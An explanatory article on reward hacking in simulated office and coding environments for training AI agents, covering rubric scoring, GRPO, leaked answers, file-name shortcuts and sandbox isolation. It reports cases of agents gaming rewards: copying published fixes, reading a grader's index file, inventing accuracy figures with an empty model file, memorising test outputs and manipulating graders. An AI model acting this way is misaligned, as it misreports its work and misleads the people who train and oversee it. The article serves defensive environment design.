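# Reward Hacking in Synthetic Professional Environments for Training AI Agents

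## What a simulated professional workplace is and how agents are trained in it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software so that it can open files, run programs and save documents as well as write text. Developers now train agents for legal, financial and office work by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, an automatic procedure scores each attempt, and an update to the model makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A real law firm is poorly suited to this training because every attempt has to start from the same state, run without outside services and cause no lasting damage. Developers therefore build a simulated workplace, with generated contracts, ledgers and emails, substitutes for the office software, a request like one a manager might send, and a method of scoring the agent's work.

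Scoring is the weak point because an agent can sometimes raise its score without doing the job, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behavior raised it. Researchers call this reward hacking. In early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories for the research group Epoch AI. These people consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a good environment. Barber and Denain also found that office workflows were growing quickly as a training domain, after an early period when most tasks came from mathematics and programming.

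### The parts of an environment

An agent trains in an environment, which consists of files, software tools, a task and a scoring procedure. The term is used loosely, however. Barber and Denain reserve "environment" for the tools and their surroundings and "task" for a prompt with its scoring. This difference matters when comparing published counts, because one imitation spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks.

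For example, a simulated workplace might involve an invented company that is up for sale. The seller has opened a data room, a shared folder where a buyer inspects documents, and it holds 40 contracts. Six of them cannot pass to a new owner unless the other party to the contract, the counterparty, agrees. The agent must write a memo identifying which ones.

The 40 contracts and a folder for finished work form the workspace. The agent acts on it through tools, such as a document reader, a search function, a word processor and perhaps a copy of the firm's filing system. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technology company Xiaomi's report on its own models, describes such copies as local programs that reproduce the real software's operations, changes of state, output formats and error messages. Each attempt runs in an isolated sandbox that the trainer can restore to a fixed starting point. The request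 is the instruction to write the memo. A rubric lists the weighted yes-or-no criteria that earn points on this one task, and a second language model, the grader, decides whether the memo meets each criterion. *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulated user, who may answer questions or replace a source file halfway through the work.

The harness is the program that connects the model to the workspace and gives it tools, instructions and memory. *Work Agents*, a survey of the field (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), treats the model and harness together as the agent, but only the model learns. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing the next action. The harness controls what information the policy receives, how it calls a tool and when it stops, so behaviour in the same environment can be quite different under two harnesses.

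### From request to reward

A rollout is one complete attempt by the agent at one task. The harness resets the workspace and passes the policy the request and a list of tools. The policy replies with an action, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the action and returns the file names. The policy then opens a contract, looks for clauses on assignment or change of control, makes a note and opens the next contract. In *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), demonstrations of professional tasks collected from a stronger model averaged 63 tool calls per attempt.

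Scoring starts once the policy has saved its memo and stopped. A program checks what can be verified automatically, such as whether the file exists in the right format or a database holds the right value, and the grader judges the rest. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026), for example, describes a training run on 1,000 office tasks in which a language model graded the delivered files using the rubric and a set of reference files. The run rewarded only the outcome, so dozens of actions received a single score. It did not penalize failed tool calls, to avoid teaching a preference for particular tools. It also did not use a more thorough grader that operates tools to inspect the work, because that would have slowed training too much.

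### Why a memo needs a rubric

When an agent is trained to fix bugs, the trainer can run its code against automated tests and score thousands of attempts without reading any of them. However, according to *MiMo-V2.6*, the tests may miss required behaviour or reject a valid solution.

A memo can't be checked by running it, as code can. It is also hard to grade by comparing its text with a reference, because two lawyers could write good memos about the same 40 contracts that share hardly a sentence, and a bad memo may contain most of the right words. The usual workaround was a reward model trained on preferences between pairs of answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models learn to reward superficial features like length and formatting, and that they need many comparisons. The method that office environments now use comes from their alternative.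 For each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer. A cheaper model then used those criteria to grade answers from the small model being trained, and the grades became the reward.

The best version beat a policy trained with a grader that simply scored each answer from 1 to 10, by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench is scored by rubric, so rubric training should do well on it. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to attribute to a similarity between training and test scoring. Neither test involved files or tools, and rubric training moved from written answers to finished office work later. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, treats grading work with no checkable answer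 as a more demanding use of rubrics than supplementing an existing test.

For the consent memo, suppose the rubric gives 2 points for each of the six contracts that the memo correctly names, 1 point for each of two facts about the deal, and 1 point for the correct file format. It also contains a negative criterion, with a weight of −3, for naming any contract that needs no consent. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula that turns such a list into a reward:

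$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

$w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader decides that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The numerator adds the weights of the positive criteria met to the absolute weights of the negative criteria avoided. The denominator is the sum of all absolute weights, here 12 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 18. An honest memo that misses two of the six contracts and gets everything else right earns 8 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 14 points, for a reward of 14/18, or 0.78.

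Gunjal and colleagues get the same arithmetic by phrasing a criterion as the absence of a fault ("The response avoids misinformation") and giving it a positive weight. Either way, avoiding a fault earns as much credit as achieving a merit, so even a blank memo in the right format gets 4 of the 18 points. Zou and colleagues limit how far one score can make up for another by multiplying scores instead of adding them. They raise the score from the programmed checks and the score from the grader to fractional powers and take the product, so a zero on either makes the whole reward zero.

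### How the reward changes the policy

A reward of 0.78 means little by itself. It might be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. The common answer is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems and which Gunjal and colleagues, Zou and colleagues and *Agent-R$^2$* all use. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the trainer compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in the group:

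$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the advantage of rollout $i$. Four memos on the consent task show the calculation, in eighteenths.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C | Memo D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the six contracts needing consent | 2 each | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| States the two deal facts | 1 each | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct file format | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
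| Names a contract needing no consent | −3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 18 | | 14 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Advantage | | 1.41 | 0.47 | −0.94 | −0.94 |

The mean is 11 and the standard deviation is about 2.12, so Memo A's advantage is 3/2.12, or about 1.41. The update raises the probability of every token, or word fragment, that the policy produced in Memo A's rollout and lowers the probability of those in C and D. GRPO caps how far one update can move these probabilities. The file format has no influence here because all four memos got it right, which raises every score and the mean by the same amount.

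Papers differ in whether and how they divide by the standard deviation when calculating the advantage. The table follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which calculates the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the group size. Dividing that sum by one less than the group size would lower Memo A's advantage to 1.22. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes leaving out the standard deviation. The advantage has the same sign under all three conventions. It is positive for a response above the group mean and negative for one below it (*OR Else*, 2026).

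The calculation uses nothing else about the memos, so training reinforces any memo that scores above the group average, whatever the reason for its score. Suppose Memo A named only three of the six contracts, but the grader credited it with a fourth because it said that "several supply agreements may raise consent issues". The memo received 14 points when it deserved 12. Its advantage is still 1.41, so the update makes the vague remark more likely, along with the careful reading that preceded it.

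Dividing by the standard deviation can make this worse. If three honest memos score 14 each and a fourth scores 15 because of one undeserved point, the mean is 14.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the fourth memo's advantage is 1.73. That one undeserved point is therefore reinforced more strongly than Memo A's three-point lead over the mean.

If all four had scored 14, the policy would have learned nothing from the group. Both Zou and colleagues and *MiMo-V2.6* discard groups in which every score is the same. For the same reason, builders want tasks that a policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Several of Barber and Denain's sources asked for a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. On a task that hard, the first rollout to score may well be one that took a shortcut.

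### Scale in 2026

People still build many environments by hand, and Barber and Denain's sources mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Language models can generate far more environments than would be affordable at those prices. Zou and colleagues produced 64,888 environments covering 14 kinds of work, with office productivity and software engineering the largest groups. Zeng and colleagues produced 112,686 tasks across 612 occupations, with about four reference files each. At $200 apiece, those tasks would have cost more than $22 million, and their some 470,000 files are too many for people to read to check whether they reveal the answers.

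The headline counts overstate how much reinforcement learning takes place. Zou and colleagues ran GRPO on only 2,873 of their environments. Zeng and colleagues instead used their tasks for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded demonstrations. Imitation offers no reward to exploit, but a model trained on demonstrations that skip the essential analysis will learn to skip it too. Xu and colleagues describe a training run by the data supplier Mercor and SkyRL, a training-software project, on 1,928 expert-written tasks. The run raised a large model's success rate on a separate set of professional tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%, so about two thousand good tasks can improve a model substantially.

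Each training step in *MiMo-V2.6* uses 1,568 prompts, drawn from programming and security as well as office work, and runs 16 rollouts on each, or about 25,000 in all. Even if only one rollout in a thousand would find a flaw, rollouts can find it many times in a single step.

### Reward hacking and where shortcuts enter

The US standards institute NIST describes reward hacking as convergence in training on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward". The agent gains reward without achieving what the task's designer wanted. This definition doesn't require intent, so it covers a policy that drifts towards vague sentences because they happen to score well, as well as one that looks for the answer key. A shortcut is any feature of the environment that lets an agent earn reward without doing the intended work.

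*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy reward, such as a rubric score, unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Across all stochastic policies, meaning all rules that pick actions with some probability, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and so useless for training, or if the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Hardly any proxy meets this condition, so a builder should not expect to prove a rubric safe. But a training run visits few of the possible policies, so the theorem does not show that any particular run will go wrong.

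A shortcut could enter the consent task at four places. The generated content may give the answer away. If the model that wrote the contracts used one stock phrase in the six consent clauses and nowhere else, the agent could find them with a text search instead of a legal reading. The software may expose the answer, for instance through an answer key in a folder that the agent can open. The grader may credit a memo for a criterion it does not meet, as it did with the remark about supply agreements. The rubric may have a gap, meaning that it penalises some fault in the work too little or not at all. The consent rubric has one, since it deducts the same 3 points whether a memo wrongly names one contract or all 34.

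Mahmoud and colleagues measure grader error and rubric gaps separately, and the two need different fixes. A stronger grader would have refused credit for the vague remark, but it would still apply the flat deduction as written.

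## Finding shortcuts in generated files and tasks

The flat deduction in the consent rubric is a fault in the scoring, but the 40 contracts or the request can also contain a shortcut before any agent runs. Generated material is prone to this because the same procedure generates thousands of workplaces, and a policy trained in them can learn the procedure's regularities instead of how to do the work. A builder can look for these regularities before training by going through the procedure step by step, then measuring how much reward an agent earns without the information the task needs.

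### What each step of a pipeline leaves behind

The pipeline in *MiMo-V2.6* starts with a planning agent that lays out the folders, chooses the software and decides what every file and database will contain. The agent searches the web to keep the plan close to fact. It also plans links between files so that later tasks require several files at once. For the company sale, the plan would list 40 contracts and mark the six that contain a consent clause.

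A plan of that kind could easily produce one issue per document. For example, one contract might have a change-of-control clause and another a limit on assignment, but no contract would have both, and none would have a clause that a later amendment deletes. This is an inference from how the pipeline works, not a reported finding. If it holds, an agent could stop reading each contract at the first problem without losing any reward.

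Other agents write the local copies of office software. A copy covers only the operations its builders chose to support, so it may accept things the real product would reject, such as a memo filed under a client number that does not exist. That is also an inference, but there is direct evidence of a related fault when a language model simulates the software. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) shows an agent looking up a customer whose record the simulating model was never given. The model fills the gaps with "plausible data" and returns an address, a date of birth and a membership level. This is by design, since the method is meant to work without a real database. But an agent that made up a customer number might get back a convincing record instead of an error. In the paper's reinforcement learning runs, the same model also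 judged whether the agent had succeeded, so there was no independent check to prevent a reward based on an invented record.

Several agents then write the files and fill the databases in parallel, all working from the shared plan. The six contracts that matter need a detailed brief, while the other 34 only have to look like contracts. The six may therefore be longer or have more specific file names, and a folder listing shows both. The difference in length is again an inference, but there is a published example for names, discussed below.

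Next, a review agent checks names, totals, dates and references across the whole workspace, and a repair step removes the inconsistencies. Many tasks would be unfair without this repair. Zeng and colleagues found that files contradicted each other in 32.82% of tasks when their planner worked file by file, and in 4.84% after they added finer planning and repair. But real records also disagree for ordinary reasons, such as a mistyped date or an old price list that nobody deleted. In a thoroughly repaired workspace, any remaining contradiction is probably the one the task is about, so an agent could learn to look for a mismatch without judging whether it matters.

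An agent writes tasks only after the workspace is finished, exploring the files and starting from a list of common professional jobs. The rubric is written after the tasks. Models of different ability then attempt each task, and a reviewer loosens criteria that reject valid work and tightens those that accept incomplete work. The developers also write adversarial solutions, which look correct but don't solve the task, to check whether they earn credit under the rubric.

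That check can't catch a shortcut in the files. An agent that picks out the six contracts by their names still submits a correct list, so even a perfect grader would give it full marks. To find the shortcut, the builder has to test the inputs as well as the scoring, by checking what the agent needs to see to produce the list.

### Requests that give away the procedure

The agent that writes a task already has the steps to the answer, and it may include them in the request. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem while generating 15,096 tool-use tasks for *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*. Their pipeline starts from a description of a person and their work, has a strong model infer the workflow that person would follow, and builds a set of tools around it. Tasks taken directly from these workflows were often over-specified. A request might amount to "check the logs, verify the database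 state, execute the rollback", and the best policy was to follow those steps.

Such a task skips the planning it should teach, and it also teaches very little of anything else. Lyu and colleagues show why with a bound on the size of the expected update:

$$\left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\right] \right\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right\|^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}\left[A(s,a)\right]}$$

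Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of that action. If the request specifies each step, the policy takes nearly the same action every time. The advantage then hardly varies, so the last factor approaches zero and the update shrinks. In a GRPO group, all the rollouts follow the same steps and get the same score.

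Their remedy is to split each task into a short request and private notes. The rewritten request says only that a checkout service is failing again and asks for a fix. The recent software release and the memory fault go into the notes of a simulated user, who reveals them if the agent asks. The risk is then that the simulated user reveals too much at once. If it answers a message such as "send me everything you know about this" with all its notes, the agent gets the hidden information in a single turn. This weakness is an inference, but a builder can test for it in minutes by sending that message.

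Detailed instructions aren't always a fault, because some managers do dictate the layout of a document. *WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) includes a complete task in which a manufacturing manager wants a review of a machine's safety guards. The request specifies the workbook's name, its five tabs, their order and most of their contents. The rubric gives 7 of its 98 positive points for naming the file correctly and including exactly those five tabs, which an agent can do without opening an attachment. The agent still needs the attachments for the costs and safety distances, so the small weight on layout does little harm here. It would do more harm if layout were worth 50 points.

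### Public documents and checked repairs

Zhu and colleagues start from real documents to try to avoid artificial material. For each of 65 occupations, an agent searches the public web for files that a person in that job would handle, opens them and rejects blank templates and stubs. It compares each file's digital fingerprint with those from earlier tasks to avoid reusing files. Other agents then generate companion files, the request and the rubric. Repairs may change these generated parts but not the public documents.

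Real documents bring clutter and phrasing that a generator might not produce, but the companion files can still be easy to tell apart from them. In the safety-guard task, the nine files specific to the factory all have names beginning with "ME042_", while three general booklets from the US workplace safety agency do not. Every measurement and price the agent needs is in a file with the prefix. The prefix adds little information here because the request already describes the booklets as background, but a policy trained on thousands of tasks with the same pattern could learn to skip files without it.

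The file-writing agent's instructions also prohibit adding unrelated material. Zeng and colleagues similarly have a reviewer check that the request refers properly to all the reference files provided. Both rules keep irrelevant material out of the workspace, but because nearly every file then matters, the agent being trained gets little practice in deciding what to ignore, which is much of the work in a real data room.

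To check a finished task, Zhu and colleagues have an independent agent attempt it, then attribute each missed criterion to the agent's ability, a faulty rubric or a faulty task. The pipeline repairs rubric and task faults until none remain, and discards a task if the same fault survives three rounds. Tasks initially averaged 1.66 rubric faults and 0.92 task faults across about 42 criteria, and both averages fell to zero. This is partly because the pipeline accepts only tasks with no remaining faults. More importantly for shortcuts, the process examines only criteria that the agent failed, so it misses leaked answers that help the agent pass.

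WorkFactory, the pipeline of Zeng and colleagues, comes closer to checking for shortcuts. Its planner works backwards from the finished document and marks each piece of information as supplied to the agent or left for it to derive. A trial agent then attempts the task and reports anything that blocks it. A repair agent fixes the problem, and a separate reviewer compares the result with the original intent, because the easiest way to unblock a task is to give away part of the answer. In their example, the agent must compare the costs of four suppliers, but one quotation does not state its freight terms. Adding a charge of $0.15 per carton is an acceptable repair, but adding the finished comparison is not, because the agent is supposed to produce that itself.

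Zeng and colleagues also counted leaks and shortcuts in three sets of 5,000 tasks. Based on the trial agent's reports, these appeared in 1.92% of tasks with file-level planning, 3.36% with more detailed planning and 0.84% after repair. More detailed planning can create more shortcuts because the plan contains more of the answer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the rate rose because the agent building the workspace copied derived results from the detailed plan into the request.

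The 0.84% is probably an undercount, because it includes only shortcuts that an agent noticed and reported while doing the job with all the files open. Only blocking problems trigger a repair, and shortcuts rarely block the work. In the repaired set, 3,479 of the 5,000 tasks had no blocking problem, so they were neither repaired nor compared with the original intent. At a rate of 0.84%, the full corpus would contain about 950 tasks with a known shortcut.

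### Answers that repeat across tasks

Some shortcuts can't be seen in any single task because they depend on many tasks having similar answers. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited the 147 environments in which they trained teams of agents and fixed 16 where giving the same answer to every task earned much of the score.

One task was to write a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible test programs in one category were supposed to fail to compile. The three best attempts scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of each score came from rejecting every program. The best honest driver scored 0.37. In another environment, an interpreter that printed "error" for every input got 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts got exactly that score. Zarov and colleagues now treat many attempts with exactly the same score as a sign that those attempts give the same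 answer to every input.

A scoring formula that gives no credit for repeating one answer may still reward guessing. A cryptography environment multiplied the success rate on valid test cases by the success rate on invalid ones. Giving the same answer every time fails every case of one type and scores zero, but guessing at random gets half of each type right and earns 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter of the available credit. In a simulation, random guessing earned about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a partial but genuine implementation.

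One of the fixes is Youden's J, a statistic that corrects for chance:

$$J = \text{share of true cases found} + \text{share of false cases rejected} - 1$$

In the consent task, naming all 40 contracts scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and naming none scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Flipping a coin for each contract also averages 0. Memo A, which listed four of the six correct contracts and no others, scores 0.67.

Agents can also memorise many answers instead of repeating one. In one environment, the agent had to write a C compiler and had access to the test programs and a working compiler, gcc. It ran gcc on the test programs and stored the outputs in a table. To prevent this, the environment used altered copies for testing, but the alterations only renamed variables and changed the spacing. The agent indexed its table by the structure of each program, matched all 518 altered copies and scored 1,247, while the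 best honest attempt scored 289. Rewriting the programs more deeply raised the table's failure rate from 0% to 98.6%. Zarov and colleagues consider generating new programs for each test the only complete fix.

These were programming tasks, so extending the results to office work is an inference. If most invoices in a set of review tasks are correct, an agent could score well by answering "no exceptions found" without reading them. If the same invented company appears in many tasks, the agent may memorize its revenue. Changing the company's name but not its accounts would be as weak a defence as renaming the variables.

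### Five tests that withhold information

Partial-input tests come from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In one dataset, crowd workers read a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks and wrote hypotheses that followed from it, contradicted it or might be true. One "might be true" hypothesis added that she was selling them to help provide for her family. Added motives like this can indicate the label regardless of the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes a simple classifier that was given only the words and word pairs of the hypothesis and did far better than always choosing the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the same test to ten datasets and recommended that future dataset reports include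 the result.

Generated text has the same weakness. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high accuracy for hypothesis-only classifiers on text from three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's text also worked better on another model's text than on text written by people, which suggests that models leave similar traces. So having a second model write the 34 unimportant contracts may not hide the six that matter.

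The first test for a workplace environment is to run an agent that stops immediately, which should score near zero. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, checks whether the database ends in the right state and, on some tasks, whether the reply contains certain text. When a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the right response is to refuse and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also produces the right final state. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. If an idle agent scores well above zero, the builder should list the criteria it satisfies and require some positive evidence of work for each, such as a refusal that cites the correct fare rule.

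The next check is to submit one fixed answer for every task in a family, such as "no exceptions found" or "all contracts need consent". The average score shows how much the correct answers repeat across tasks, and the individual scores show which tasks share them. Zarov and colleagues recommend that constant, empty and do-nothing policies all score about zero, and they write automated tests to enforce this.

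The third test gives a capable agent the request without the files. The agent will often legitimately score above zero, since the request may specify a file name or a layout. The builder should therefore check the score on each criterion. In the safety-guard task, points for the five tabs are harmless, but a correct safety distance of about 34.8 inches would need explaining. Either the request reveals the number or the model has memorized it. Memorization is a real possibility when a pipeline uses public documents, which may have been in the model's training data.

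In the fourth test, the agent receives the request and a list of file names but cannot open any files. The improvement in score over the third test measures how much the names help. Repeating the fourth test with file sizes and dates included shows what else the listing reveals.

For the last test, the builder restores the agent's full access but gives the files neutral names and shuffles their order. The builder must also update every mention of a file in the request and in other documents, or broken references could lower the score. The score should barely change. A clear drop suggests that the agent was relying on names or positions, though some drop is legitimate, since people also use file names to decide what to open first. The test works best on a policy that has already trained in the environment, because a fresh model has had no chance to learn the pattern.

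A high score on a partial-input test proves that a shortcut exists, but a low score doesn't rule one out, because an untrained model may overlook a pattern that reinforcement learning would find over thousands of rollouts. The 2018 studies dealt with this by training a classifier, and a builder can train one on file names, sizes and opening lines. A hundred tasks like the consent memo provide 4,000 labelled contracts. The builder should test the classifier on tasks it has not seen, and score it with J rather than accuracy, because a classifier that always answers "no consent needed" is right 85% of the time.

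### The consent task from file names alone

Suppose the agent writing the six important contracts named them after the counterparties, as in "Halden Freight supply agreement", while the agent writing the other 34 used names like "contract_07". An agent that sees only the folder listing can pick out the six odd names and list them in a memo. The table shows that memo's score under the rubric from the previous section, along with the results of the other tests, assuming that the two deal facts are inside the files.

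| Submission | Consent contracts (12) | Deal facts (2) | Format (1) | No wrong contract (3) | Total (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memo at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Blank memo | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All 40 contracts listed | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| The six with unusual names | 12 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Six at random, after renaming (average) | 1.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Honest Memo A | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 14 |

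The agent that opened no files earns 16 of 18 points, or 0.89, and beats the honest memo. It would earn full marks if the request mentioned the two deal facts. With neutral file names, the same agent can only guess. Six random picks from 40 contracts include 0.9 correct ones on average, which lowers the expected score to 2.8 points, or 0.16. The original file names therefore add 0.73 to the agent's expected score.

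In training, the shortcut would also reduce the credit given to honest work. If the name-reading memo replaced Memo B in the earlier group of four, the scores would be 16, 14, 9 and 9. The shortcut's advantage would be 1.30, and Memo A's would fall from 1.41 to 0.65. Each update would then reinforce reading the folder listing more strongly than reading the contracts.

The table shows two further problems. Listing all 40 contracts earns 13 points, only one fewer than Memo A, because the deduction is flat. A memo with one right contract, one wrong contract and no deal facts earns 3 points, one fewer than a blank memo, so a weak policy could learn to write nothing.

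With the flat deduction, the score can also fail to show how much the file names reveal. If ten files had unusual names and the six were among them, an agent listing those ten would earn 13 points, the same as for listing the whole folder. J would be zero for the whole folder but 0.88 for the ten, since the agent finds all six and correctly leaves out 30 of the other 34.

To remove the shortcut, the builder can apply one naming rule to all 40 files after they are generated, and give the writing agents equally detailed briefs for contracts that need consent and contracts that don't. Some of the 34 contracts that don't need consent should contain consent clauses that do not apply to this sale, so that searching for the word "consent" doesn't single out the other six. The builder should then rerun the file-name test with file sizes included, because those six may still be the longest files even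 with ordinary names.

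## Closing leaks and checking the records the agent leaves

Even with neutral file names, an agent could copy the answer to the consent task if the finished memo were in the workspace. A pipeline that writes a reference answer for each task has to store it somewhere, and an agent may reach it through a leftover file, an error message or the internet. Most documented cases come from coding, where many tasks use public projects whose answers are online. The same routes exist in a simulated office, but there is much less evidence that agents use them there.

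### Published fixes and misplaced answers

In a repository-repair task, the agent receives an old version of a software project and a bug report, and automated tests score its repair. The project's developers have usually fixed the bug already, so later versions contain the answer. *MiMo-V2.6* gives five examples of agents looking for it. One agent, assigned to repair a fault in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and read the corrected code. Others downloaded a corrected file, copied a newer version of the whole project, or followed a bug ticket to the change that had closed it. The fifth checked which newer versions existed, a step towards copying one.

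A working engineer might sensibly look up a published fix, but a policy that earns its reward this way in training gets no practice diagnosing bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

An office task has the same weakness if it is based on a real acquisition and a public filing lists the contracts that needed consent. None of the reports discussed here describes an agent finding such a filing. The closest documented case involves web research. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the company trained its open-weight model Beam, mentions datasets, papers and blogs that contained the training questions and their answers. The company blocked those pages.

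Answers can also sit next to the task files. In one task from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), an agent had to search a 50 MB service log and list the matching records, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 model found an index file meant for the grader and copied the list from it in two calls. The equivalent in a data room would be a contract register with a hidden "consent required" column, or document properties that the generator did not clear.

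Thaman also describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a statistical model and report its accuracy. The agent read the submission checker, saw that it only tested whether the figures were present, then invented plausible figures and attached an empty model file. An office checker that only confirms that a valuation cell contains a number would also accept an invented valuation.

### An audit of 147 environments

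Zarov and colleagues give the most detailed published account of such faults. They audited their environments before and during the training of Avalon-M1, merging 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Every one to three days, they took 10,000 to 100,000 sessions and reduced each to a record of its tool results, errors and the reason it ended. They searched these records for events that should never happen, such as two final results in one session, and counted the sessions lost to software failures. They also looked for suspicious commands, such as attempts to read the grader's files. They examined clusters of identical scores and the three best sessions in each environment, reconstructing the submitted work from its edit history to see what it did. They confirmed each finding in the raw logs before changing anything.

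The table gives their six categories of reward hack. The office equivalents are inferences. The counts cover all kinds of environment, and one environment can appear in several categories.

| Category | Environments fixed | Documented example | Office equivalent | Evidence from office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference leakage | 60 | Feedback names the hidden tests | An error message quotes the rubric | Indirect |
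| Recoverable solutions | 14 | Project history contains the later fix | A reference memo remains in the workspace | Indirect |
| Delegation | 15 | A server meant to be written in Rust runs a Python program | An agent asked to build a financial model pastes in a finished one | No case reported |
| Lookup tables | 2 | A compiler stores known outputs | An agent memorises a recurring company's figures | No case reported |
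| Constant answers | 16 | An interpreter always prints "error" | Every review ends "no exceptions found" | No case reported |
| Reward design | 11 | Reward rises with the number of tool calls | Reward rises with the number of files opened | No case reported |

Reference leakage was the most common problem, and it usually came from text that the environment sent to the agent. In SWE-rebench V2, a public collection of coding tasks, every failed submission returned a list of the hidden tests with their results. Zarov and colleagues changed the feedback to give only correctness, scores and counts. They include rubrics among the leaked items but don't describe a case from office work.

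Pipelines already guard against leftover reference memos, which is indirect evidence of the problem. Reflection AI has an agent write the request, source documents, model deliverables and rubric for each professional task in a single folder, then runs a separate check that the answers are protected. The closest observed fault is from Zeng and colleagues, who found derived results in the request.

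Zarov and colleagues list ordinary software faults alongside the hacks because the faults also distort the reward. Failures that ended sessions affected 49 environments, and wrong grades or broken tasks affected 34. For instance, if a grader fails on very long documents and returns a zero, training will teach the policy to write shorter ones, whatever their quality. The trainer can retry or discard a lost session, but it uses a false zero as if it were a real score.

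### Removing the answers and restricting the network

The first repair is to delete everything that reveals the answer. Developers often build a coding environment with the correct solution applied, to check that the task is solvable, and the build leaves traces of that solution. *MiMo-V2.6* therefore deletes build logs, test outputs, leftover patches and generated program files. It also cleans caches outside the project folder and removes all project history after the starting version.

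For the consent task, the builder should copy only the request and the 40 contracts into a fresh workspace, instead of deleting the answers from the folder where the pipeline wrote them. The builder should also leave out comments, tracked changes and document properties, because a generated contract may carry a note such as "consent clause inserted here". The rubric and reference memo should stay on a server that the agent's tools can't reach. Zarov and colleagues follow this rule for reference answers and bring hidden tests into the sandbox only when scoring a submission.

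Deleting local copies of a fix is not enough if the agent can download it again. Zarov and colleagues removed later fixes from the version history in OpenSWE, another set of coding tasks. In one audit after that change, the agent still downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest. Someone who saw only the average across all 66 would have had reason to think the policy was learning to repair software.

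The second repair is therefore to restrict network access. The simplest way is to cut the sandbox off from the network, but some tasks need outside material. Zarov and colleagues allow or refuse individual sites, addresses and types of request, and enforce these rules outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change them. An environment may have wide access while it installs software, but the rules tighten before the agent's first command. The rules also have to cover indirect sources, since a package registry that the agent needs may offer a later version of the project it is repairing.

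A due-diligence task could let the agent use a statute database but block its access to company filings made after the date of the simulated sale. A saved local copy of the statutes would be even safer and would give every rollout the same text.

Network rules can't remove information the model has already learned. In a cricket-betting environment, the policy won 61.8% of its bets, while the market's odds implied 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues consider this consistent with the model having learned the results of past matches before training began. A simulated acquisition based on a famous real one carries the same risk, which could be detected with the earlier test, where the agent gets a request without the files.

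### Scoring outside the agent's sandbox

Even in a clean workspace, scores can be false if the scoring program runs there, because the agent may be able to alter the program or a file the program relies on. Zarov and colleagues found a test runner that read its result from a file the agent could have written. They now assume an agent can change almost anything in its sandbox, and inspect the sandbox from outside.

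The third repair is to score the work in a separate environment. For software tasks, Reflection AI tests the submitted patch there, so changes to the agent's own system don't carry over. For professional work, it has the agent produce reports and spreadsheets in an untrusted sandbox. A language model with tools then opens the files in a trusted sandbox, checks calculations and sources, and applies the rubric.

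In the consent task, only the memo and a copy of the final records would pass to the grader. This prevents an agent from editing the scoring program, but the grader still reads the whole memo, including any sentence written to influence it. To address this risk, Reflection AI uses another model during training to look for attempts to manipulate the grader, and gives those attempts zero reward.

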